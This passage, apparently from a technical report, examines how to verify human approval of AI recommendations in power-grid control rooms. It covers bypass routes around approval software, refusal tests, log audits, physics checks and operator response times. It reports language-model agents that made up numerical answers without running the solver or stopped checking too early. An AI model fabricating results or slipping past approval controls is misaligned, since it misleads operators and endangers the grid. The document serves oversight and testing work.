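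There is also disagreement about what "enable" requires of the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to read it narrowly and treat a paragraph in the manual as enough. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider that never finds out whether its warnings work cannot know whether oversight is effective. They seem right about the law's purpose, but its wording gives them less support, since "can" oversee and "enabled" to stay aware both describe what people are able to do.

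Proving a breach would be difficult on either reading. One bad approval rarely establishes bias, because careful operators also make mistakes, and re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the training material and the time stamps on decisions. They also warn that a provider that fears liability for automation bias may overcorrect by designing its software to encourage rejection, while the deployer bears the consequences when people reject sound advice. An operator who turned down a good switching proposal for the overloaded line might have to pay for a slower remedy, or run out of time to find one.

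### North American standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved them, and companies that break them can be fined. The standards specify who runs the grid, but they do not prescribe an approval step for AI. PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate for the role. TOP-001 requires the company that operates a transmission area to act to maintain its reliability, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Other companies in the area must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements.

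NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation is therefore not an operating instruction, even if it is worded as a command. It becomes one when an operator, who must be certified, issues it. Under these standards, an auditor can check the operator's authority and qualifications but has no basis for objecting if the operator approved the recommendation without reading it.

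NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. Neither the paper nor NERC's warning about people who are in the loop "in name only" is binding, so a company that disregards either one breaks no standard.

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, govern access and changes to important control systems. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the vendor HSI, points out that the standards' drafters did not have self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. A company may have good control over who installs software but no rule for a model that retrains itself on recent data.

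### Voluntary guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

The most specific official advice is not legally binding. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance distinguishes passive AI from active AI, which roughly matches the division between decision support and active control.

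For passive systems, it advises companies to put the AI's recommendations through their existing change-management process. That suits CAISO's outage requests or a maintenance plan, where reviewers have hours or days, but few such processes can reach a decision in the 15 minutes available for the overloaded line. A control room would need a faster procedure with the same elements, including a named approver and a record.

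The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. A person then steps in when a measurement crosses a limit, instead of approving every action. That may be sensible engineering, but it is not a human-in-the-loop policy for the actions that stay within the limits. The agencies also recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

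Several of its other recommendations make a policy easier to verify. It advises companies to test AI outside production systems first, keep an inventory of AI components, audit regularly, and log the AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. Without that separate identity, an auditor may be unable to tell which commands came from the AI.

### Inspecting the configuration and permissions

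An inspection begins with a list of every account, program and connection that can send a command to equipment. The AI tool's account should not be on it. If approved actions go out automatically, only the software that makes the final check before dispatch should have that permission. The inspector then looks for ways to bypass that check, such as a vendor's remote-support link, an old script or an emergency login. The inspector also reads the settings for expiry times, fallback actions and automatic approvals.

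Inspectors also need to check the people who oversee the AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It wants to see the named reviewer, that person's decision authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the AI behaves abnormally. In a control room, the inspector can compare the approval software's user list with the duty roster and the operators' certificates. This would reveal, for example, a retired supervisor who can still approve switching from home.

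This check can prove that the settings allowed no other known route on the day of the inspection, but not that the same settings applied last month or that the software follows them. It will also miss any connection that nobody listed. CISA's preferred network design reduces this last problem by sending data out of the control system to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. An operator can then enter each approved action by hand, which replaces the risk of a connection into the control system with the smaller risk that the operator types something other than what they approved.

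### Trying to get past the approval step

Settings describe what the software should do. To find out what it does, engineers connect a copy of it to simulated equipment and send commands that it ought to refuse:

- a command with no approval
- a command whose approval has expired, or which the software has already used once
- an approved command with one detail altered, such as a different breaker
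- a command approved by someone without authority for it
- any command while the approval service is switched off

The last of these catches a common design fault. Programmers often write software to keep running when a supporting service stops responding. This keeps a website available, but it would let a grid tool send commands without approval during a failure.

The engineers also need to send an approved command and confirm that it goes through, because a test system with a disconnected cable would pass every refusal test. Mylonas and colleagues guarded against this problem by also running their model without the approval layer.

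Trying 30 different routes for sending a command ten times each is a better test than trying one route 300 times. If engineers drew 300 attempts at random from all the commands the system could face and it refused every one, they could be 95% confident that it would let through fewer than about 1% of such commands, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Repeating one route doesn't justify that confidence, because software faults don't occur at random. A program that refuses a command from one screen 300 times will probably refuse it again, even while commands from a forgotten script get through every time.

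A successful test proves that the tested version of the software, with the settings used in the test, refuses the commands that were tried. To extend the result to the live system, the company has to show that the live system has the same version and settings. It may also be able to try a few commands on the live system, using equipment that is already disconnected for maintenance.

### Matching each action to an approval

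The live system's own history shows whether the policy applied in practice. An executed action passes if exactly one approval meets all of these requirements:

- it is for the same action, in every detail
- its time satisfies: approved < executed ≤ expiry
- the approver was on shift and had authority for the action
- no other executed action has used it

Auditors have to start from the equipment's record of actions and look for the approval behind each one. An action that bypassed the approval step doesn't appear in the approval log, so an auditor who starts there will miss it.

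This invented log covers one day. Each recommendation expires five minutes after it appears, and the approver was on shift and had the necessary authority in every case.

| Executed | Action | Recommended | Approved | Expiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12:40 | Open breaker 12 | 09:09:00 | 09:12:35 | 09:14:00 | Valid |
| 10:47:15 | Cut plant P by 50 MW | 10:41:30 | 10:43:50 | 10:46:30 | Expired |
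| 11:30:02 | Close breaker 12 | None | None | None | No approval |
| 13:04:15 | Raise plant Q by 30 MW | 13:03:00 | 13:04:10 | 13:08:00 | Valid |
| 15:20:06 | Open breaker 31 | 15:20:00 | 15:20:04 | 15:25:00 | Valid |

Three of the five actions pass. The approval log alone would show that operators gave four approvals in time, but not that breaker 12 closed at 11:30.

The approval may be missing because the operator closed the breaker on their own initiative, so there was no AI recommendation to approve, or because an automatic scheme closed it. The auditor has to find out which account sent the command. If it was the AI's account, the policy had a gap in coverage. If it was the operator's, the auditor still has to rule out that the AI was using the operator's login, which is why CISA's advice about a separate identity matters. An auditor who excluded all commands from human accounts at the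 start would miss this case.

The cut at plant P was logged 45 seconds after its approval expired. The two systems' clocks may disagree. If the equipment's clock ran a minute fast, the command went out at 10:46:15 and was valid. If the clocks agree, the software either skipped its final check or made it and then left the command waiting in a queue. The engineers can try to reproduce the delay on the test system. They shouldn't dismiss it just because the cut did no harm that day, as the same fault could release an approved command after a breaker had changed position.

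Matching every action to an approval is worth the effort because samples miss rare failures. Suppose a year's log holds 10,000 actions, two of them unapproved. An auditor who examines 100 at random has about a 2% chance of finding either one. A program can check all 10,000 against the approval records, so people need to investigate only the few that don't match.

A complete match proves that an authorised account gave a valid approval for each recorded action during that period. This holds only if the records are complete and unedited, so the company should keep a copy that the people who run the approval software cannot change. Even then, the log shows which account gave the approval, but not who was using it.

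### Examining approval times

The last entry in the log passes every rule, but the operator approved it four seconds after it appeared. The other three approvals took 215, 140 and 70 seconds. If simulating the switching takes 30 seconds, nobody could have simulated the last proposal in those four seconds.

A short approval time can prove that the operator did not carry out a particular check in that interval. It cannot prove carelessness, because the operator may have studied the same switching action ten minutes earlier, when the tool first proposed it. A long time proves even less, since an operator who took three minutes may have spent them on the telephone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to use this kind of evidence, which is more persuasive when it shows a pattern. An operator who approves 40 proposals in ten minutes spends an average of 15 seconds on each, whatever the explanation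 for any single approval.

If a company set a minimum time before the approve button works, operators would soon learn to wait it out, and the log would no longer be useful as a warning. Recording which evidence the operator opened is more informative, though an operator can open a simulation result without understanding it.

To find out whether operators notice errors, the company has to run a seeded-error test, which puts known errors in front of them. The other checks can't show this, because in a month when every recommendation was sound, the configuration, refusals, matched log and approval times could all look the same whether operators reviewed carefully or only appeared to.

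### After a software change

Each result applies only to the software and settings that produced it. A new connection for the AI tool requires another inspection of permissions, and an update to the approval software or the SCADA system requires another round of refusal tests. Changing the clocks can also cause errors in matching records.

Frequent updates make manual testing time-consuming. If a vendor releases a new version every week and a full manual test takes two days, testing takes 104 days a year. It is more practical to automate the refusal tests, block any version that fails them, and have a program compare permissions with the approved list every day. People can then focus on new routes that the automated tests do not cover.

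The checks are worth repeating after an update to the AI model, even if the permissions and the approval software stay the same, because a better model can change how people behave. If approval times fall from two minutes to ten seconds in the month after an upgrade, the company has reason to find out whether operators are still reading the recommendations, even though the software still holds every one for approval.

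## Which recommendations reach the operator

An operator can reject only the recommendations the software shows. Many designs run a physics check before the approval step and discard recommendations that would break the grid's limits. Some also estimate how likely each recommendation is to be wrong, and send it for human review only when the risk is high enough. These filters determine how much the operator has to read and which errors are left to find.

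### The physics check

The physics check repeats the control room's power-flow calculation with the proposed action included. The software calculates the voltage at every connection point (a bus) and the flow on every line, then compares them with the limits. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sets these limits at 95% to 105% of nominal voltage and 100% of each line's rating. The N-1 criterion also applies, so fully checking one proposal on a grid with 5,000 elements takes 5,001 calculations, one with every element in service and one for the loss of each element.

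Many recent AI agents run the calculation themselves and revise a proposal until it passes. In the tutorial's example, an agent simulates the loss of a line, finds the voltage too high at two buses, lowers the settings of some generators, then recalculates and finds no violations. *Grid-Agent* (2025) also checks for new violations elsewhere and restores its simulated grid to the earlier state if a plan has not improved it.

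But a language model may skip the calculation. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that some models, notably DeepSeek-R1, occasionally made up numerical answers without calling the solver. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software layer that controls their model, the solver or the grid data supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. With the layer in place, the software inserts every number. Agents can also stop checking too soon, which *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) measures by limiting their validation runs. The company should therefore make the check compulsory rather than leave it to the AI.

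Operators are a poor substitute for the solver when checking AI recommendations. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) argues that only recalculation exposes violations of network physics, and that a person skimming the AI's explanation can't see them because the explanation can still read well.

The check removes some kinds of error more effectively than others. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural network in which one AI agent forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a third controls the batteries and limits renewable generation. They inserted errors into the agents' messages. Without protection, the system carried out about 38 faulty actions in each 16-day run. With a power-flow check and automatic repair of the flagged actions, it carried out none, and the share of bus voltages outside the permitted band fell from 0.07% to 0.0002%.

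The same check was almost useless for detecting bad forecasts. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and guessing would score about 0.04, it scored 0.87 for voltage estimates, 0.66 for actions and 0.05 for forecasts. The calculation takes the forecast as an input, so it has nothing to compare the forecast with. These misses did little harm in the simulation, where only 3 of 257 errors inserted into forecasts and voltage estimates led to an unsafe action. But the simulation's network model was always correct, and a control room can't assume that its own model will be.

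### What the check lets through

In the overloaded-line example, the AI's proposal moves 90 MW off the line. Suppose the third line is rated for 300 MW and already carries 240 MW. In the outdated model, the 90 MW takes the parallel route, so the third line stays at 80% of its rating and the proposal passes. But the breaker on that route is open. If all 90 MW goes to the third line, it will carry 330 MW, or 110%.

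Faulty measurements can make the check wrong in the same way, and old data can be hard to detect when its values are consistent with one another. Bahi and Masrur replayed messages that were an hour or a day old, and even their own verifier, which they had trained on such cases, scored only 0.22 at finding them. A power-flow model also omits some facts entirely, such as a crew working beside a line or a technician's report that a breaker is slow to open.

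Checking the solver's output doesn't help with any of this. *GridMind* (2025), a different system from *Grid-Mind*, accepts a result only if the calculation has reached a solution and the power balances almost exactly, which confirms the arithmetic. Mylonas and colleagues caution that "deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same outputs, not that the inputs are right.

The physics check therefore changes what the operator has to look for. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong, 40 because they break a limit in the model and 10 because the model is outdated or lacks a relevant fact. The check removes the 40, so the operator receives 960 proposals, 10 of them wrong. The error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 96, but rerunning the same simulation won't reveal any of the remaining errors. To find them, the operator needs other information, such as the age of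 each breaker reading, the maintenance log or a telephone call to the substation.

When no proposal passes, the software has to show the operator that there is an overload and that it has no remedy, because the list of recommendations is also empty when the grid is healthy.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, C the cost of carrying out a wrong one, and r the cost of reviewing it. Without review, the expected loss is p × C. With review, the company pays r and, if the operator catches every error, loses nothing more. Review is therefore worthwhile when

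p × C > r, or equivalently p > r / C

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $50. A recommended switching action has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $200, more than the cost of review, so the recommendation goes to the operator. Advice to move a maintenance job by a day has a 2% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost only $1,000. The expected loss is $20, so the advice takes effect without review even though it is ten times as likely to be wrong. If operators caught only half of the errors, the expected loss would have to exceed $100 to justify a review.

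Review costs more when the operator is busy. During a storm, five minutes of an operator's attention might be worth $500 because other problems are waiting. The switching action, with an expected loss of $200, would then no longer qualify for review unless the storm also raised the chance or cost of an error. To keep human review under stress, a company has to list the actions that always need it, regardless of the formula's result.

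The company also needs a way to decide when an output is doubtful. One method, conformal prediction, gives it control over false alarms. The software scores how unusual each new output is and flags it if it is more unusual than 95% of outputs known to be sound. This should flag about 5% of sound outputs. In Bahi and Masrur's simulation, it flagged 5.07% of them at times when no errors had been inserted, but 16.7% of those that appeared alongside a faulty output. The operator would therefore get false alarms most often when something had gone wrong. The method also gives no guarantee about how many errors it misses.

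### When the AI is confident and wrong

Routing by uncertainty fails when the estimate of p is wrong. Given the outdated breaker position, the switching tool might estimate a 0.01% chance of error and an expected loss of $10, so the proposal would skip review. The true chance of error is close to 100%, but nothing in the tool's inputs indicates this.

Comparing the answers of several models is a common way to catch errors, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. Bahi and Masrur trained five forecasters and flagged any forecast that the group did not reproduce. This method scored a near-perfect 0.99 at finding errors they had inserted. It flagged only 19.4% of the load-forecast errors that the original forecaster made by itself, because all the models had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes. A company that tested such a detector only with artificial errors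 would greatly overestimate its ability to catch real ones.

A few errors in recommendations that a tool rates as almost certainly correct can cost more than skipping review saves. Suppose a tool assigns each of 10,000 switching recommendations a 0.01% chance of error, or one expected error in total. If 20 are wrong because of an outdated model, and each error costs $100,000, the loss is $2 million. Reviewing all 10,000 would have cost $500,000, so review would have saved money if operators had caught more than a quarter of the errors.

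### A competition for agents that ask for help

The best-known attempt to make a grid agent signal its own limits is a competition that the French grid company RTE ran in 2021. RTE had held contests for autonomous agents since 2019, and the agents had improved steadily. But according to *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), they were still far from perfect, and operators would not trust them to run a grid alone. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and results of the 2021 contest, which attracted 100 participants.

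Each agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 week-long scenarios divided into five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power plants. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. If any customers lost supply, the scenario ended in failure.

The new element was an alarm. When an agent predicted that it would fail, it had to raise an alarm in advance and identify one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble. An alarm counted if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure. The ideal was 35 minutes, which would give an operator time to study the problem. No operators took part, and agents received no help after raising an alarm.

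To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget, α:

- after an alarm, α falls by 1
- in every step without an alarm, α rises by 1.5/288 (1.5 a day), up to a maximum of 3
- an agent needs a budget of at least 1 to raise an alarm

A full budget thus allows three alarms in quick succession, and each one takes 16 hours to earn back.

The alarm score for a scenario was 100 if the agent avoided failure and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid alarm m minutes earlier, the paper gives the score as

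100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid 70%. A needless alarm cost nothing except budget, so the score did not directly reward agents for being selective.

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 scenarios. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. They were much worse at naming the area of the grid. The published scores don't fit the printed formula, but they do fit a version that squares the timing term |35 − m| / 25. On that reading, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area, so an operator who trusted those eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

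Xd_silly averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 132 simulated days that it kept the grid running. It announced five failures in time. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then overcame. In its three unannounced failures, the last alarm came only ten minutes before the end, too late to count. Marot and colleagues explain that such failures often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line.

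The agents' designs account for some of the difference between them. Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only when none of them relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina looked only one step ahead and combined fixed rules with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. It used up its attention budget faster and had too little left for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly. In one scenario it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and had no budget left for another.

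Marot and colleagues also tested how hard it is to predict failure for different kinds of agent. They compared an agent that never acted with an expert agent that used simulation to choose its actions. To each they added a simple rule that raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert. Simulating the loss of further lines raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the easy problems, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Marot and colleagues concluded that the winning agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

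### Warning methods since 2021

The 2023 contest instead required agents to raise an alert when they could not have handled the loss of a line in the next hour, whether or not the loss happened. Agents no longer had to guess when the opponent would strike, which had caused many of the late alarms in 2021. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the contestant Artelys, gives the top three alert scores as 61.1, 49.0 and 46.6. Artelys' own agent had the highest, although its nearest rival was slightly better at running the grid (61.9 against 61.5), so skill at control and at predicting failure are at least partly separate. Artelys reports that it finished first overall, while *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) places it second.

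Researchers have also trained separate models to predict an agent's failure. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) uses data from more than 40,000 failed runs to predict whether an agent will fail within 5, 15 or 25 minutes. Its model distinguishes imminent failure from survival with 87% accuracy, but may still raise too many false alarms for a control room. If failure is near in 1% of five-minute steps and the model is right 87% of the time in both safe and dangerous steps, it would raise about 37 false alarms a day, compared with the 1.5 alarms a day that the 2021 attention budget allowed.

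AI4REALNET's method for predicting an agent's failure separates two sources of doubt. AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure* describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unpredictable demand and generation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from grid states unlike those in the agent's training. For the second, a neural network learns to imitate the agent and gives each possible action i a number αᵢ that grows with the evidence for it. The uncertainty is

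u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

where K is the number of actions. With four actions and no evidence, each α is 1 and u is 1. If evidence for one action raises the sum to 40, u falls to 0.1.

The software combines both measures with a forecast of the grid an hour ahead to predict whether the agent would fail if a particular line went out. Language models then turn the predictions into rules, and a program translates the rules into English for the operator. The project's documentation gives no accuracy figures, and one of its examples contains a translation error. The rule predicts failure when epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.79, but the English sentence has "at most 0.79". This reverses the warning, so an operator who relied on it would trust the agent in unfamiliar conditions.

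Even with a correct translation, a high u means only that the grid state in the data is unfamiliar. If the data wrongly show a breaker as closed, the state can look ordinary and have a low u. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project has also developed conformal prediction and a set of 62 performance measures, with protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust.

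### Reviewing everything or a selection

Some designers keep every decision with the operator. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an agent built for autonomous control so that it lists switching actions in under three seconds and the operator chooses among them. By contrast, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that supervision by operators cannot keep scaling up as grids become more complex.

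The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of the workload. Xd_silly took 23.5 actions a week and raised about 4.4 alarms. If an operator needed five minutes to review an action, reviewing them all would take about two hours a week. If each alarm led to a 35-minute study, the alarms would take another 2.6 hours. Reviewing only the alarms would therefore save two hours a week, in return for letting every other action through unseen. That is a bad bargain on a grid of this size, but the balance changes as the number of actions grows:

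| Actions per week | Time to review all, at five minutes each | Share of one desk staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | 2 hours | 1% |
| 235 | 20 hours | 12% |
| 2,350 | 196 hours | 117% |

CAISO's outage system receives more than 700 new requests a day, which would take 58 hours a day to review at the same rate. Averages also understate the workload at the busiest times. If an agent proposed an action in each of four consecutive five-minute steps, the reviews would take all 20 minutes, leaving the operator no time for the rest of the grid.

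Selection reduces approval fatigue when the volume of recommendations is high, but the human-in-the-loop policy then covers only the selected actions. The others are active control without approval. It would make sense to review every switching action while there are few of them, and to use selection for frequent advice whose errors are minor and reversible.

A company that filters recommendations should also send the operator a random sample of the cases the filter would have let through without review. If 20 of 10,000 such cases were wrong, a 5% sample would have a 64% chance of containing at least one of them and would take about 42 hours to review. The sampled cases should look the same on screen as the ones the filter selected, because an operator who knew the software considered a case safe would have less reason to examine it.

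## Whether a person has time to act

An operator may be able to recognise a wrong recommendation and have the authority to refuse it, but still run out of time. Before the harm occurs, the control room has to notice the problem, find its cause, decide what to do and carry out the action:

detection + diagnosis + decision + execution < available time

The available time runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. For the overloaded line it was 15 minutes. Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the overload, four to find the cause and three to choose a remedy. Opening a breaker takes one more minute, for a total of nine. Rescheduling a power plant instead takes six, for a total of 14, which leaves one minute to spare.

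A company that uses average response times to check whether operators have time to act will be too optimistic. If operators have 15 minutes and take nine on average, but need more than 15 one time in ten, the approval step will fail in those cases, probably when the control room is busiest.

AI advice saves less time than it seems to because the operator needs time to check it. If a tool cuts diagnosis from four minutes to ten seconds, but the operator spends three minutes checking its explanation, the saving is 50 seconds. The company gets the full saving of 3 minutes 50 seconds only if the operator skips the check.

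### From milliseconds to days

Some actions must happen faster than a person can respond. In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) simulate power plants that disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high. They assume the relays wait between zero and one second before disconnecting a plant. A STATCOM, an electronic device that steadies the voltage, starts to respond after 20 milliseconds, and a plant's own controls after 100 milliseconds. Equipment that a person switches by hand responds after 30 seconds. For frequency control, the EU's guideline on transmission system operation requires the first reserves in continental Europe to be fully active within 30 seconds.

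Slower actions take minutes or hours. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica, gives examples from that day. After power began to oscillate at 12:19, a change in exports to France was under way by 12:22 and a change in exports to Portugal by 12:27. One gas plant needed an hour and a half to start, and another up to two and a half hours.

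| Action | Time | Source of the figure | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay disconnects a plant | 0–1 second | Albustami and colleagues (assumed) | No |
| STATCOM or plant controls adjust the voltage | 20–100 milliseconds | Albustami and colleagues (assumed) | No |
| First frequency reserves reach full output | Up to 30 seconds | EU guideline | No |
| Operator switches a reactor by hand | 30 seconds | Albustami and colleagues (assumed) | Only if the problem develops slowly enough |
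| Exports to a neighbouring country start to change | 3–8 minutes | Red Eléctrica | Yes, if somebody has prepared the change |
| A gas plant starts up | 1.5–2.5 hours | Red Eléctrica | Yes |
| Switching to relieve congestion | Later the same day or the next day | Viebahn and colleagues | Yes |

Congestion can also become urgent. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that took a 400 kV line out of service. A couple of minutes later, an unexpected drop in generation started to overload other lines. One of them disconnected, and part of the country separated from the rest of the grid and collapsed. A couple of minutes may be enough for an operator to approve a remedy that is already simulated and on the screen, but it is hardly enough to start the analysis.

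### Response-time rules in nuclear and process plants

Other hazardous industries have written down how much time a person needs to respond. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically and work without human intervention for fast-acting faults, typically those needing a response in less than 30 minutes. By that standard, the 15 minutes available for the overloaded line would be too little time to rely on an operator.

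Process plants allow shorter response times but expect more failures. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the American industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety, assumes that a person with ten minutes to respond will fail one time in ten. With 40 minutes, the figure can fall to one in a hundred. Both figures apply to a simple, well-documented action after a clear and reliable signal. Reviewing an AI tool's switching proposal is harder, so one failure in ten is probably optimistic for a grid operator with ten minutes.

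The two rules differ partly because they have different purposes. The nuclear rule is for deciding what to automate, while the process figures are for estimating how much protection one safeguard adds to the others. The hazards differ too. After a serious fault, a reactor almost always needs to shut down and stay cool, so designers can automate the response without knowing the exact cause. A grid has no equivalent response, because disconnecting customers is the harm that operators are trying to prevent. In Spain in 2025, disconnecting customers also made the underlying problem worse.

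### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. AI advice did not cause the blackout, but the event is relevant here because operators lacked the time to switch in equipment that could have helped, and because investigators timed the event to the second. The main findings come from the final report, published in March 2026, of a 49-member expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies.

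The problem in the Iberian blackout was high voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that voltage depends on reactive power, which exists only in alternating-current circuits. Capacitors produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while coils absorb it and lower the voltage. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded. To bring the voltage down, operators can connect a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs the surplus reactive power.

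Spanish operators switched their reactors by hand. Only ten conventional power plants, mostly in the centre and north, were continuously adjusting their reactive power that day. Wind and solar plants kept theirs in a fixed ratio to their output, as Spanish rules required, so when they generated less, they also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already rising.

At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing across the Iberian Peninsula 0.63 times a second. At 12:19, a slower swing of about 0.2 times a second began between Iberia and eastern Europe. Following a protocol shared by the French and Spanish grid companies, operators connected more lines, reduced exports and set the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. They also disconnected shunt reactors because the swings had pulled the voltage down.

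The oscillations had subsided by 12:22, but the grid now had more lines in service, less power flowing through them and fewer reactors to absorb the surplus reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says that the measures worked against the oscillations and naturally led to higher voltage, which was still within the permitted range.

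EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and calls the measures relatively ineffective. Red Eléctrica defends the measures, but it also traces the first oscillation to a solar plant and reports that the oscillation stopped once the plant stabilised, so it is hard to know how much the operators' actions contributed. Neither account disputes that the measures raised the voltage.

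Operators started to reconnect shunt reactors at 12:22, and by 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. The voltage then rose quickly, and over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that this reduction alone removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. ENTSO-E concludes that operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time because manual switching took too long.

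| Time | Seconds after 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
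| 12:33:24 | 84 | The Spanish system collapses |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, the local voltage rose from about 418 to 424 kV. Relays at other plants detected the high voltage and disconnected them too, so less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose again. The frequency fell as generation was lost, and automatic schemes disconnected customers to restore the balance between generation and demand. The schemes worked as designed, but the lower demand raised the voltage further.

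### When the clock started

The time operators had to act depends on which event counts as the first usable sign. They had 22 seconds between the first major trip and the loss of synchronism, less than the 30 seconds that Albustami and colleagues allow for switching a reactor by hand. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel judged in its report that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only automatic control by generators, STATCOMs and direct-current links could have limited the voltage.

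Counting from 12:32:00, there were 57 seconds before the first trip. The 30 seconds for manual switching include detection and communication, which would leave 27 seconds to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. An AI tool might have proposed the right reactor in one second, but a person would still have had to check and approve the proposal, and one reactor might not have been enough.

Operators would also have had difficulty recognising the rise as dangerous. The voltage had gone up and down all morning, and at 12:30 it was within limits. Near Granada it was still only 417.9 kV at the moment of the trip, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. An alarm set at that limit would have sounded only after the plants had disconnected. Albustami and colleagues point out that a plant's relay often measures the voltage on the far side of a transformer, where the control room does not monitor it.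 pv magazine also reports that operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

The operators had almost 11 minutes from 12:22, when the voltage began to recover. They had time to reconnect some reactors, and did, but not to start a power plant. Red Eléctrica asked for a gas plant in the south, and the owner offered to have it running at 14:00.

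The operators might have had time to act from 10:30. EPRI reports that high voltage disconnected a large customer at around that time and criticises the operators for not moving the grid into a safer state afterwards. A plant that takes an hour and a half to start could have been running by noon if they had asked for it at 10:30. Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing significant happened before 12:00. Both are interested parties, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and EPRI's clients own power plants.

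EPRI also heard recordings, which Endesa supplied, of operators discussing a shortage of plants with voltage control in the south. The operators said that one obstacle to getting more was the market's order of dispatch, which favours the cheapest plants. If they believed they weren't allowed to depart from that order, extra time would not have helped them, because they needed to know that they had the authority to do so.

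Detecting a problem earlier can thus gain far more time than reacting faster. Albustami and Taha propose a calculation, based on physics instead of machine learning, that tests in advance whether an event would push any plant's relay past its setting before the controls could respond. On a simulated grid of 2,000 connection points that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, the calculation flagged the event that set off the cascade. They built that grid after the blackout, so the result doesn't show that Red Eléctrica would have had the data to make the same prediction on the day.

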